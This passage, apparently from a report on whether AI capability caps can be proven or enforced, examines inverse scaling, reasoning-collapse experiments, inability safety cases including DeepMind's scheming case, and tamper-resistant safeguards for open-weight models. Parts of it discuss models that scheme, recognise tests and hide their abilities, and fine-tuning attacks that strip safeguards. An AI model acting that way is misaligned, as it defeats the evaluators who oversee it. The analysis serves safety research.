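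That last cause can make performance fall and then rise as models grow. Suppose a question asks which of two animals is *not* a mammal. A small model guesses and scores 50%. A larger one can identify mammals but overlooks the "not", so it picks the mammal and scores far below 50%. A still larger one takes the "not" into account and answers correctly. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested larger models on the contest's 11 tasks and found this fall and rise on six of them. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on every task became either U-shaped or flat. When the models used intermediate reasoning, performance on many of the U-shaped tasks rose steadily with size.

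Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse, making up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. On these, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41% to 54%. Selecting problems that large models fail exaggerates the effect, and according to the paper's title, limiting the length of answers reverses the ranking. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a similar effect from extra compute at run time, on tasks built so that accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer.

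In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often a model's score on a task followed smoothly from its loss. It did on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend.

The experimental set-up could also change the result. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice quiz, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other changes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range, while a second group with a wider range improved more visibly. A regulator who saw only the first group's results might have concluded that performance had reached a plateau.

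*Small-Scale Experiments* relies on the more hopeful finding that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even when they differ in size or architecture. Developers can use this finding to choose between designs, but regulators can't use it to predict which abilities will appear at a loss that nobody has reached. It also no longer holds when a developer changes the data.

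### A ceiling announced in 2025

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported an apparent ceiling for the best reasoning models of the time. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In the river puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. The other two puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers along a line and rearranging stacks of blocks.

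Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, with 25 samples for each puzzle at each level of difficulty. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. On easy puzzles, non-reasoning versions of the same models did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on hard ones. As puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although most of their token allowance was unused. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

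*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, disputes this on three grounds: the models reached their output limits, some of the puzzles had no solution, and the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

The first objection explains only part of the collapse. At about ten tokens a move, a 13-disk solution takes around 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. But an eight-disk solution takes only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens, and almost none of the solutions Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried for puzzles of that size or larger were right.

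The second objection is correct, but it doesn't explain every failure. Apple's team used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, and under the puzzle's rules such a boat can never get six or more pairs across. We can't learn anything about the model from a score of zero on those puzzles. But three pairs can cross in 11 moves with the two-person boat the team used for them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at that too.

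The third objection is the most useful for judging the claimed ceiling. Claude made about a hundred correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in the river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues themselves suspect that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the model saw few of them in training. If that is the reason, the point of collapse depends on the training data, which a developer can change.

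Small errors also build up over long solutions. If errors are independent and each move is 99.7% accurate, a model completes the five-disk puzzle 91% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 46% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle 5% of the time. A constant error rate can therefore produce a steep fall, and a tenfold lower rate would shift that fall to puzzles with about three more disks. Claude's results fell more steeply, from nearly perfect at five disks to almost nothing at eight. It also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten. A constant error rate doesn't fully explain these results, and the shrinking amount of working may be part of the cause.

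The experiment is good evidence that those models, without tools, failed on those puzzles, but poor evidence of a barrier for the method. The models failed even when the prompt contained the solution, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out long procedures. A model with tools can avoid that problem by writing a program. The open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 show that the 2025 collapse was not a limit on reasoning in general, though they don't show that these systems could write out a thousand disk moves without tools.

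### Tested and attainable ability

Apple's team measured what particular models did with particular prompts. A capability ceiling is a limit on the best result anyone could get from those models, with any prompt, tools or further training. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out, whereas success proves that the ability is there.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same point about harm. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so most evaluations underestimate the risk. It lists several ways to narrow the gap. Testers can use a version of the model that was not trained to refuse harmful requests, give the model tools, or slightly alter its weights and internal activity. They can also allow many attempts, which helped greatly in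 the bug-fixing experiment. These methods can raise the lower bound but can't turn it into an upper bound, because the testers may have missed a better prompt or tool.

Testers can also run out of hard tasks. METR (2026), a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish the bound. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on other evidence, including past trends and some information from Anthropic. METR would have had to develop more hard tasks to get a bound from testing alone.

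### Inability arguments

Developers already use limited ability as a reason to consider a system safe. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An inability argument is the part that claims the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the claim holds "regardless of how it is modified or used", and the evidence cited is training that makes the model refuse forbidden requests "across tested scenarios". A developer who wrote this would be drawing a conclusion about every possible modification from the few that someone had tried.

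*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a more careful argument, which Google DeepMind made about Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It claimed that successful scheming requires both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. The evidence that Gemini lacked them came from proxy tasks, which are simpler tests that stand in for the real situation. The reviewers commend DeepMind for setting out its reasoning explicitly and for releasing the tests.

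A schemer would need both abilities, so the conclusion holds if either finding is right. If each finding had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. But *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds a later safety case from DeepMind's, points out that both findings rest on the same kind of proxy test. One flaw in the method could make both findings wrong, and the chance of that might be close to 10%.

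It also warns that tools, memory and accumulated context could make the working system capable of stealth when the tested model was not, and that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. The second problem is especially difficult here because recognising a test takes situational awareness, one of the abilities DeepMind was trying to measure, and a model with enough of it could hide it. Many of these objections would defeat a case that relied on inability alone. The later case therefore relies mostly on controls and other safeguards, and the paper says there is a strong argument for dropping the inability part altogether.

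Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also relies partly on its models' limited ability. The first claim in its argument about misalignment is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation it lists is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly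 light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

METR had much more access to private data for a second review, from November, which covered the automation of AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but thinks the July models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Experts with extensive access could not say for certain whether existing models had crossed a threshold, and a regulator relying on a cap would have to answer the same question about models that nobody has built. DeepMind and Anthropic argued only that particular models lack an ability now, which is easier to show, and neither argument implies that the next model will lack it too.

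### What experiments can establish

A single verified run above a score of c refutes the claim that no recipe in a method can exceed that cap. Kim and colleagues did something similar when they trained a small model to beat the floor fitted to an earlier recipe. Before relying on a proposed cap, a regulator could offer a prize for exceeding it. If nobody won, that would be better evidence for the cap than if nobody had tried, provided the prize was large enough to attract people who were good at the work.

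Experiments can also put a limit on expected near-term improvement. In the worked example, the two curves predict losses of 0.80 and 0.84 at ten times the compute of the largest experiment. A regulator who did not know which curve was right could still expect the loss to stay at about 0.80 or above, provided the curve did not bend. But Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in compute requirements, and at that rate better algorithms would have the same effect as ten times the compute in about two years. The regulator would therefore have to keep repeating the experiments, and a task score could still jump between them.

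In the most informative experiment, researchers use a mechanism to predict the plateau before anyone measures it. For example, the recurrent model's 1,024-bit memory has room for about thirty telephone numbers, so the model should plateau near thirty numbers, or near sixty if the memory doubles. More layers, data or training should not raise the plateau while the memory stays the same. Experimenters could publish these predictions, test several memory sizes and let a rival team choose all the other settings.

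If the plateaus appeared where the experimenters had predicted, a tuning fault would be an unlikely explanation, because it would have to produce the predicted number at every memory size. A plateau well below thirty would suggest that training was failing to make full use of the memory, and one well above it would mean that some information was reaching the answer without passing through the memory. Apple's team had not predicted how many disks it would take for a model to fail, so its results could not distinguish a limit of the method from a weakness of the 2025 models.

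Even a successful prediction covers only the recipes that the rival team tried. For the telephone numbers, the limit on what 1,024 bits can hold also applies to the recipes the team did not try.

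## Can a trained model be made to resist further training?

Developers could also train a capable model with ordinary methods and then make that model hard to improve. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune. A little extra training often restores a skill that the developer had suppressed.

Since 2022, several groups have tried to make trained models resist further training. Most of their methods aim to stop a model from learning a chosen skill, and none caps general ability, but they are the main direct attempts to build a system that gains little from added training compute.

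### Training against a simulated opponent

The idea first appeared in Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. Their program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on the blocked task for a few steps and measures how well the copy has learned. It then goes back to the original weights and shifts them in the direction that would have made the copy do worse. At the same time, it keeps training the original on a permitted task, because otherwise it could succeed by wrecking the whole network. In effect, it minimises

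(loss on the permitted task) − (loss on the blocked task after simulated fine-tuning)

After thousands of rounds, the weights should be at a point where ordinary training on the blocked task gets stuck. This point is like the local maximum in the dead-end proposal, created on purpose for one task.

Henderson and colleagues tried this on a very small language model that read professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify the person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even an untrained network learned the blocked task from ten examples. They wanted the protected model to learn the blocked task no better from a given number of examples than a network with random weights, and they roughly achieved this. An older technique, which removes information without simulating later training,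 made no difference. Simulating 16 training steps was enough, although the attackers in the test took up to 1,000.

The experiment measured how much data an opponent needs to train the model on the blocked task, and left measuring the compute needed for later work. The researchers also warned that blocking may be difficult when data is plentiful, because even a network that starts from random weights can then learn the task.

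Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to larger image models in *SOPHON*. They took a model that had learned to recognise ten easy classes of photograph and blocked it from learning CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in the experiments on network depth. After 20 passes over the new images, an unprotected model reached about 85% accuracy, while the protected one reached between 10.4% and 15.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The protected model's accuracy on its original task fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%.

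But a network trained from scratch on the same images reached 62.7% accuracy. An opponent who found the protected model useless would train a new one instead, so the protection lowers the opponent's accuracy by about 22 percentage points rather than 70. Deng and colleagues accept this and call training from scratch the opponent's worst case. The opponent could also do better than 62.7%, which came from a short run on half of the training images. Residual networks trained from scratch passed 93% on CIFAR-10 in 2015.

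In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a modern language model with eight billion parameters. They first suppressed its knowledge of a hazardous subject, then ran 750 rounds of training against simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps each. When the loss rewarded high error after the attack, the model learned to disrupt the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding uncertainty in the model's predictions instead worked throughout the simulated attack.

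They tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The scores below are averages on multiple-choice questions where random guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Unprotected model | Protected model after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% |

The earlier methods in the comparison mostly ended with scores close to the unprotected model's. But the new method also weakened the model in other subjects. In the biosecurity version, accuracy on unrelated general knowledge fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, a loss of 30% of the model's margin over guessing. Since blocking one subject did this much damage elsewhere, the technique looks unpromising for limiting general ability while keeping a model useful.

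### How long the protection lasts

Testing a method against 26 opponents gives little evidence of how it would fare against another. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and another with good reported results. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the original papers claimed the methods could withstand, and found that small differences in how the test was run could make a protection that had looked durable fail.

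Qi and colleagues compare an honest claim about durability to the rating on a safe. One common rating certifies that an expert with a limited set of ordinary burglary tools will need more than 15 minutes to break in. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. They grant that the protections may still make attacks harder and that later versions may do better. Part of the problem is that testers often check a model only before and after an attack. *TamperTest*, a newer testing framework, instead scores the model throughout the fine-tuning.

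### Leaving the knowledge out

Fine-tuning may bring back a suppressed skill so quickly because the knowledge is still in the weights. A developer can avoid this by never teaching the model that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to hazardous biology. The stricter of their two filters removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

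The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier protections had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a protection that the team had added to an unfiltered model after training.

However, the filtered models did well on questions that came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding a second protection, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, prevented this, but no combination the team tried resisted an opponent who could both fine-tune the model and supply the missing material. Filtering therefore limits a model's knowledge but leaves its ability to read and reason intact. In a larger system, a search tool could supply what was filtered out.

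The figure of 10,000 steps also depends on the test. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran their own fine-tuning tests on ten protections, and all ten failed. In one setting, the strictly filtered model took about 126 steps to score above 60% on hazardous-biology questions, which was longer than the other nine took but far fewer than 10,000. The two tests may not have measured the same thing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard biology questions, so they removed those that models could guess without reading the question. On the full set, a model can raise its score partly by getting better at multiple choice.

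A more basic problem with using filtering to cap general ability is that this ability presumably comes from nearly all of the training text, so there is no small set of documents to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of the documents, and they found that it does not reliably prevent broad tendencies such as toxic language.

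### Locks that apply to every task

Two methods from 2026 slow down all later training instead of blocking a chosen skill, which brings them closer to what a regulator would want. The method from Rosati and colleagues comes with proofs. The largest safe training step shrinks as the loss surface becomes more sharply curved. Even with the best training method of its type, the number of steps needed to guarantee a given loss grows as √L, where L is the sharpest curvature, so making L ten thousand times larger requires a hundred times as many steps.

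A designer can increase L without changing what the model does. Suppose a small part of a network multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again. Multiplying by 1/1,000 and then by 1,000 gives the same output, but now any small change to the first number has a thousand times the effect. Rosati and colleagues did this to selected parts of a large model. At strong settings, the rescaling barely changed the model's ordinary test scores, but the usual training methods then broke the model instead of teaching it.

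They then prove that an opponent who understands this kind of protection can restore fast training by making the model larger. The extra size grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the defender's multiplier, so each further tenfold increase in the multiplier adds roughly the same number of parameters. At the strongest setting tested on one small model, the opponent had to train about 5 billion parameters instead of 876 million, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The theorem covers every method that slows training through the weights in this way, and the team concludes that this approach cannot provide security against a capable opponent.

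A running network can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but training has to keep or recompute them to work out how each weight contributed to the error. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) exploit this difference by replacing certain blocks of a language model with chains of more than 140 very thin layers. These chains have about the same total number of weights as the original blocks and give nearly the same output. The new model is only moderately slower to run but much harder to train.

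They define the strength of a lock as a ratio. A lock has factor κ if, for every task and every target score,

cost of reaching the target from the locked model ≥ κ × cost of reaching it from the original

where each cost is the cheapest that any strategy can achieve. In the main test, on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the locked version needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its own best loss as the original needed to get there. It also had to repeat some calculations to save memory, which raises the ratio to 6.4. Measured in computing time with unoptimised software, the ratio was 109, but Sakamoto and colleagues say this overstates what a well-equipped opponent would pay. The lock also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 40.3% to 36.8%.

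Better software cannot reduce the 6.4 figure, but a strategy the team did not try might. The locked model never reached the original's best loss, which would look like a ceiling on a graph. But the team also found that converting the locked model back to a normal design takes about as many resources as locking it did, and the result can then be trained as usual.

### Learning from a model's outputs

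An opponent could get around any lock on the weights through distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an existing one using only its outputs. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this costs about the same order of magnitude as training a model from scratch.

Some researchers have therefore tried to build models whose outputs are poor training data for other models. A model gives a probability to every possible answer, and the full list is more informative than the top choice alone. If an image model gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 20%, a "student" model trained to imitate it can also learn that the two look alike. In 2021, Haoyu Ma and colleagues trained "nasty teachers", image models that kept nearly all their accuracy but gave misleading probabilities to the wrong answers. Students that imitated them performed poorly. Later that year, Souvik Kundu and colleagues reported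 students that learned much better from such teachers. In 2025, Dionicio and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Rosati's, proposed a related defence for open language models called teacher scrambling.

Such defences can spoil only the information that users don't need. If a model writes correct proofs or working programs, anyone can collect them and use them as ordinary training text. The designer could prevent that only by making the answers worse. Without the probabilities, a student model may need more examples, but here too the defence doesn't limit what the student can learn.

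### A price with an upper limit

Someone who wants a model that performs at level p will take the cheaper of two routes:

price of p = the smaller of (cost of improving the protected model to p) and (cost of training a new model to p)

Protection raises only the cost of fine-tuning the protected model. An attacker never has to spend more than it would cost to train a new model from scratch, and the papers on language models reflect this limit by excluding attackers who can afford to do that. Protecting one model's weights therefore cannot set a capability ceiling while a better method is available to everyone else. The barrier is a cost, as it was for kernels with fixed features, and this one falls as algorithms improve. If fine-tuning became three times cheaper every year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite for AI training in general, that would cancel a 6.4-fold increase in about 20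 months.

Defenders of these methods reply that it may be enough to make safeguards difficult or expensive to remove. Most people who download a model have little money or skill, and some would remove a safeguard only by accident. Compute can be the smallest expense. An undated forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 training steps in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $200. But O'Brien and colleagues point out in the paper that the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they drew on had cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more.

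Making fine-tuning require more compute could also complement limits on compute. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the longest attack on the filtered models took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors would not see such a run. They would see the same model being trained from scratch, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A method that made fine-tuning require as much compute as training from scratch would therefore push attackers into runs that the treaty covers.

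That would be valuable, but monitoring would begin only if unlocking a model took nearly 800 times as much training as the longest attack. Nobody knows whether larger models are easier to make resistant. According to the forum post, there was no known rigorous study of how resistance changes with model size. Resistance also protects less once one group has unlocked a model, because that group can publish the new weights and everyone else can download them without repeating the training.

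## What would a proof of a cap have to state?

A cap is easy to prove for some methods. One example is a program that predicts the next bit in a sequence from only the last 50 bits. Each test sequence is a new block of 100 random bits, repeated over and over. After the first 100, every bit is a copy of the one 100 places earlier, which the program can't see. The 50 bits it can see come from separate coin flips, so they give no information about the next one. The program therefore predicts 50% of the bits correctly on average, whatever its size, weights, training data or compute.

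The proof is sound and relies on no unproved assumptions about computation. But if a developer widens the window to 100 symbols, the predictor can copy the oldest symbol it sees and score 100% after the first 100 bits. Widening it to 60, 80 or 99 symbols makes no difference, so a developer who tried those sizes first would see a flat curve and might stop there.

### Seven requirements

The predictor meets the formal definition of a cap, but a regulator would need much more than that:

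1. The class has to include the changes that developers ordinarily make, such as size, depth, data, training procedure, context length and cheap processing of the input. The predictor's class leaves out context length, which is one number in a settings file.

2. The dangerous ability has to depend on the task, and the cap has to be below the level it requires. Nobody needs to recall 100 random bits to break into a computer, and most people who heard the bits once would also score about 50%.

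3. The limit has to hold however anyone adds compute, including through loops, tools and extra copies. A short program that saves the sequence and pastes the bit from 100 places back into the window takes the predictor to 100%. So does a second copy that reads the 50 symbols before the window and passes on the oldest. Guo's thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, would fail here even if its ceiling were a theorem, because its abstract reports that systems with tools beat leading reasoning models on a software benchmark at about a third of the cost per task.

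4. The proof should either avoid assumptions that might fail or name them, since AI systems refuted three widely believed ones in 2026. Even the predictor's cap depends on the bits being truly random. If a program generates them from a 32-bit seed, there are only about 4 billion possible sequences, and the 50 visible bits almost always identify the right one. A predictor that had learned the generating program could search the seeds and score nearly 100%.

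5. The limit has to apply to systems of a size that people build. One theorem about multi-layer transformers is true but would need a prompt of about 10^77 tokens to rule out even a tiny two-layer model. A usable theorem would give the highest possible score for a stated model size and input length.

6. The method has to do useful work below the cap, cheaply enough to compete with deep learning, as the dead-end proposal requires. No theorem can establish this, so someone has to build the system and find customers. If the predictor's symbols are letters, its window holds about nine words.

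7. An inspector needs a practical way to tell whether a system belongs to the class. A theorem about 50-symbol windows is no help if a company can hide a longer window in code that nobody checks.

### A cap that rounding removed

It can be hard to tell whether a system belongs to a class, even with the whole program available. Without the fixed function normally applied to each unit's sum, a network's layers are linear. A stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single one, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6, so adding layers cannot make such a network better than the best single layer.

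OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a three-layer network that got past this limit by exploiting rounding. Its arithmetic replaced numbers smaller than about 10^−38 with zero. If m is that threshold, adding 0.4m and 0.5m and then dividing by m gives 0, because both numbers become zero first, while dividing each by m and then adding gives 0.9. The order would make no difference in exact arithmetic, so the computation was not linear near zero.

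OpenAI scaled the network's signals down into this range. Because backpropagation doesn't account for the rounding, OpenAI instead trained the network with evolution strategies, a method that estimates how to improve the weights by trying small changes to them. The network correctly classified 96.7% of new images of handwritten digits, compared with 92% for the same network trained with backpropagation.

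The theorem about linear layers is still true, but it didn't describe the arithmetic the machine did. An inspector who read the program would have found only multiplications and additions and would probably have approved it. A proof for regulators would have to cover the arithmetic that real chips do.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program that inspects code can correctly decide, for every AI system, whether the system stays under the cap. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, provided that some programs have the property and others don't.

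No checker can decide, for every program, whether it scores above c on the chosen task. Suppose one could. Given any program Q, we could write a new program that first runs Q and then, if Q finishes, answers the questions using a system known to score above c. The new program scores above c exactly when Q finishes, so the checker would also determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every Q.

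But the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove things about a single program, or about a family of programs designed to make proofs possible. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that structural properties, such as having at most 100 states, remain decidable. If a programming language prevents programs from reading more than 50 symbols back, the length of that window is also a structural property, and the coin-flip argument shows that it limits their behaviour. A checker could approve only programs whose structure it recognised and reject all others, including many harmless ones.

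Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend this approach for alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but point out that designers can build provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They argue that the guarantee should come from the architecture instead of being imposed on a finished model.

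A designer could try to build a capped method in the same way, but would also have to prove that the cap survives when the operations are combined. The other guarantee that Melo and colleagues want, that the system always halts, survives combination in some designs but doesn't limit ability much. A timer that stops a program after a year makes it halt, but the program could do a great deal in that year.

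Real computers have finite memory, so in principle an inspector could settle any question about one by checking every state it can reach. In practice there can be far too many to check, since even 1,024 bits of memory have about 10^308 possible states. A cap must also hold for systems of every size. Gumbau Mezquita cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no general procedure can confirm every statement that is true of all finite systems. Some particular statements can still be proved, and the argument about the 50-symbol window is an example that covers predictors of every size.

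Gumbau Mezquita goes further and concludes that an algorithm can certify a system as permanently safe only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, which would exclude any general system that keeps modifying itself. The conclusion is convincing for a certifier that has to handle arbitrary systems and arbitrary changes, but it doesn't hold for every design. A predictor could retrain itself and change its behaviour every night, and its score on the repeated bits would stay at 50% as long as the retraining could not alter the window. Gumbau Mezquita treats such restrictions as sacrifices of generality. That is a serious drawback for someone who wants a safe general system, but a capped method is meant to give up some generality.

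### An attempt to cap all of machine learning

The most ambitious claim of a general barrier comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), who are mostly cognitive scientists. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources needed become unattainable as situations grow more complex. If they are right, no method that learns from human data can feasibly produce such cognition.

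They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. She draws examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random guess looks human. The extra amount ε(n) can be small, but it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

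The program only has to do slightly better than random guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 1,000 and ε(n) = 1/n, a program that succeeds 1.1% of the time is good enough. Ingenia may also fail in most of her attempts to find such a program, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible. She knows that a suitable program exists, because the argument assumes that human cognition is a kind of computation.

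The proof links her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem's input is a source of examples, each an n-bit string with a one-bit label. The source is guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either some short, fast program predicts the label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to decide which case holds. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP.

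Now suppose that a fast learning method could do Ingenia's task. It could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the human response.
2. Test the program it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin flip, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

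The promise makes the last step reliable. If a perfect short program exists, the learning method must sometimes do better than chance, and if none exists, no program it produces can do noticeably better than chance. The procedure would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, and van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learning method exists.

They apply this conclusion to current AI. They think any system that people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", impressive in casual tests but wrong in exponentially many situations. They also don't think engineers could succeed by modelling one mental capacity at a time, because a fast way to build the pieces and combine them would be a fast way to model the whole.

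### Which distribution?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the first step of that procedure. The description of Ingenia's task defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof gives the learning method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a fast program can sample. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on those examples without contradiction.

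The theorem can therefore be read in two ways. If Ingenia's method has to work for every such distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some simple functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If her method only has to work for human behaviour, the theorem would be about AI, but the proof does not establish it.

Guerzhoy argues that nothing in the proof's mathematics is specific to people. If human behaviour were replaced with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, the same proof would "prove" that no fast method can learn to classify them, which neural networks have done well since 2012. The argument would also apply to deciding whether a picture is brighter than mid-grey, a trivial task.

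Similarly, the logic puzzle 3-SAT is NP-hard, but a particular 3-SAT puzzle may be easy, and a fast method solves every puzzle whose clauses have only two parts. To show that human behaviour is hard to learn, someone would have to identify what makes its particular distribution hard.

One defence of the proof is that its distributions aren't completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to sample from them. Van Rooij has presented this restriction as significant. Guerzhoy replies that it still allows many things that people never do, such as computing a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover the input from the output.

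A better defence might be that people can follow any algorithm, so human behaviour includes some of the hard cases. But people have limited working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may be much easier if the training data include the written steps, and the task may become unnatural if they don't. Neither a learner nor another person could predict messages that someone had encrypted with a secret random key, for instance. Guerzhoy adds that people may mostly follow algorithms that already exist as computer code, which a learner could find in its training data.

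A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that make a method better at learning some patterns than others. Networks designed for images are built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, which helps with photographs but would be useless for scrambled data. Some method might have built-in assumptions that suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy does not claim to know of one, and accepts that the objection leaves open whether human behaviour is tractable to learn.

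The objection is decisive against the theorem as a claim about AI. Existing systems also seem to meet the theorem's low standard for written text. Chinchilla gives the next token of human writing a probability of about 14%, as a geometric average, while a random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would be right at most 0.01% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues expect apparent successes of this kind to fail under rigorous testing or in more complex situations. But their theorem requires only slightly better results than chance, and it doesn't give a level of complexity at which beating chance becomes impossible.

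The theorem is also conditional. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that arguments like this assume P ≠ NP and, more strongly, that fast programs cannot solve every problem in NP even if they can use randomness. The refutations of 2026 did not disprove either assumption.

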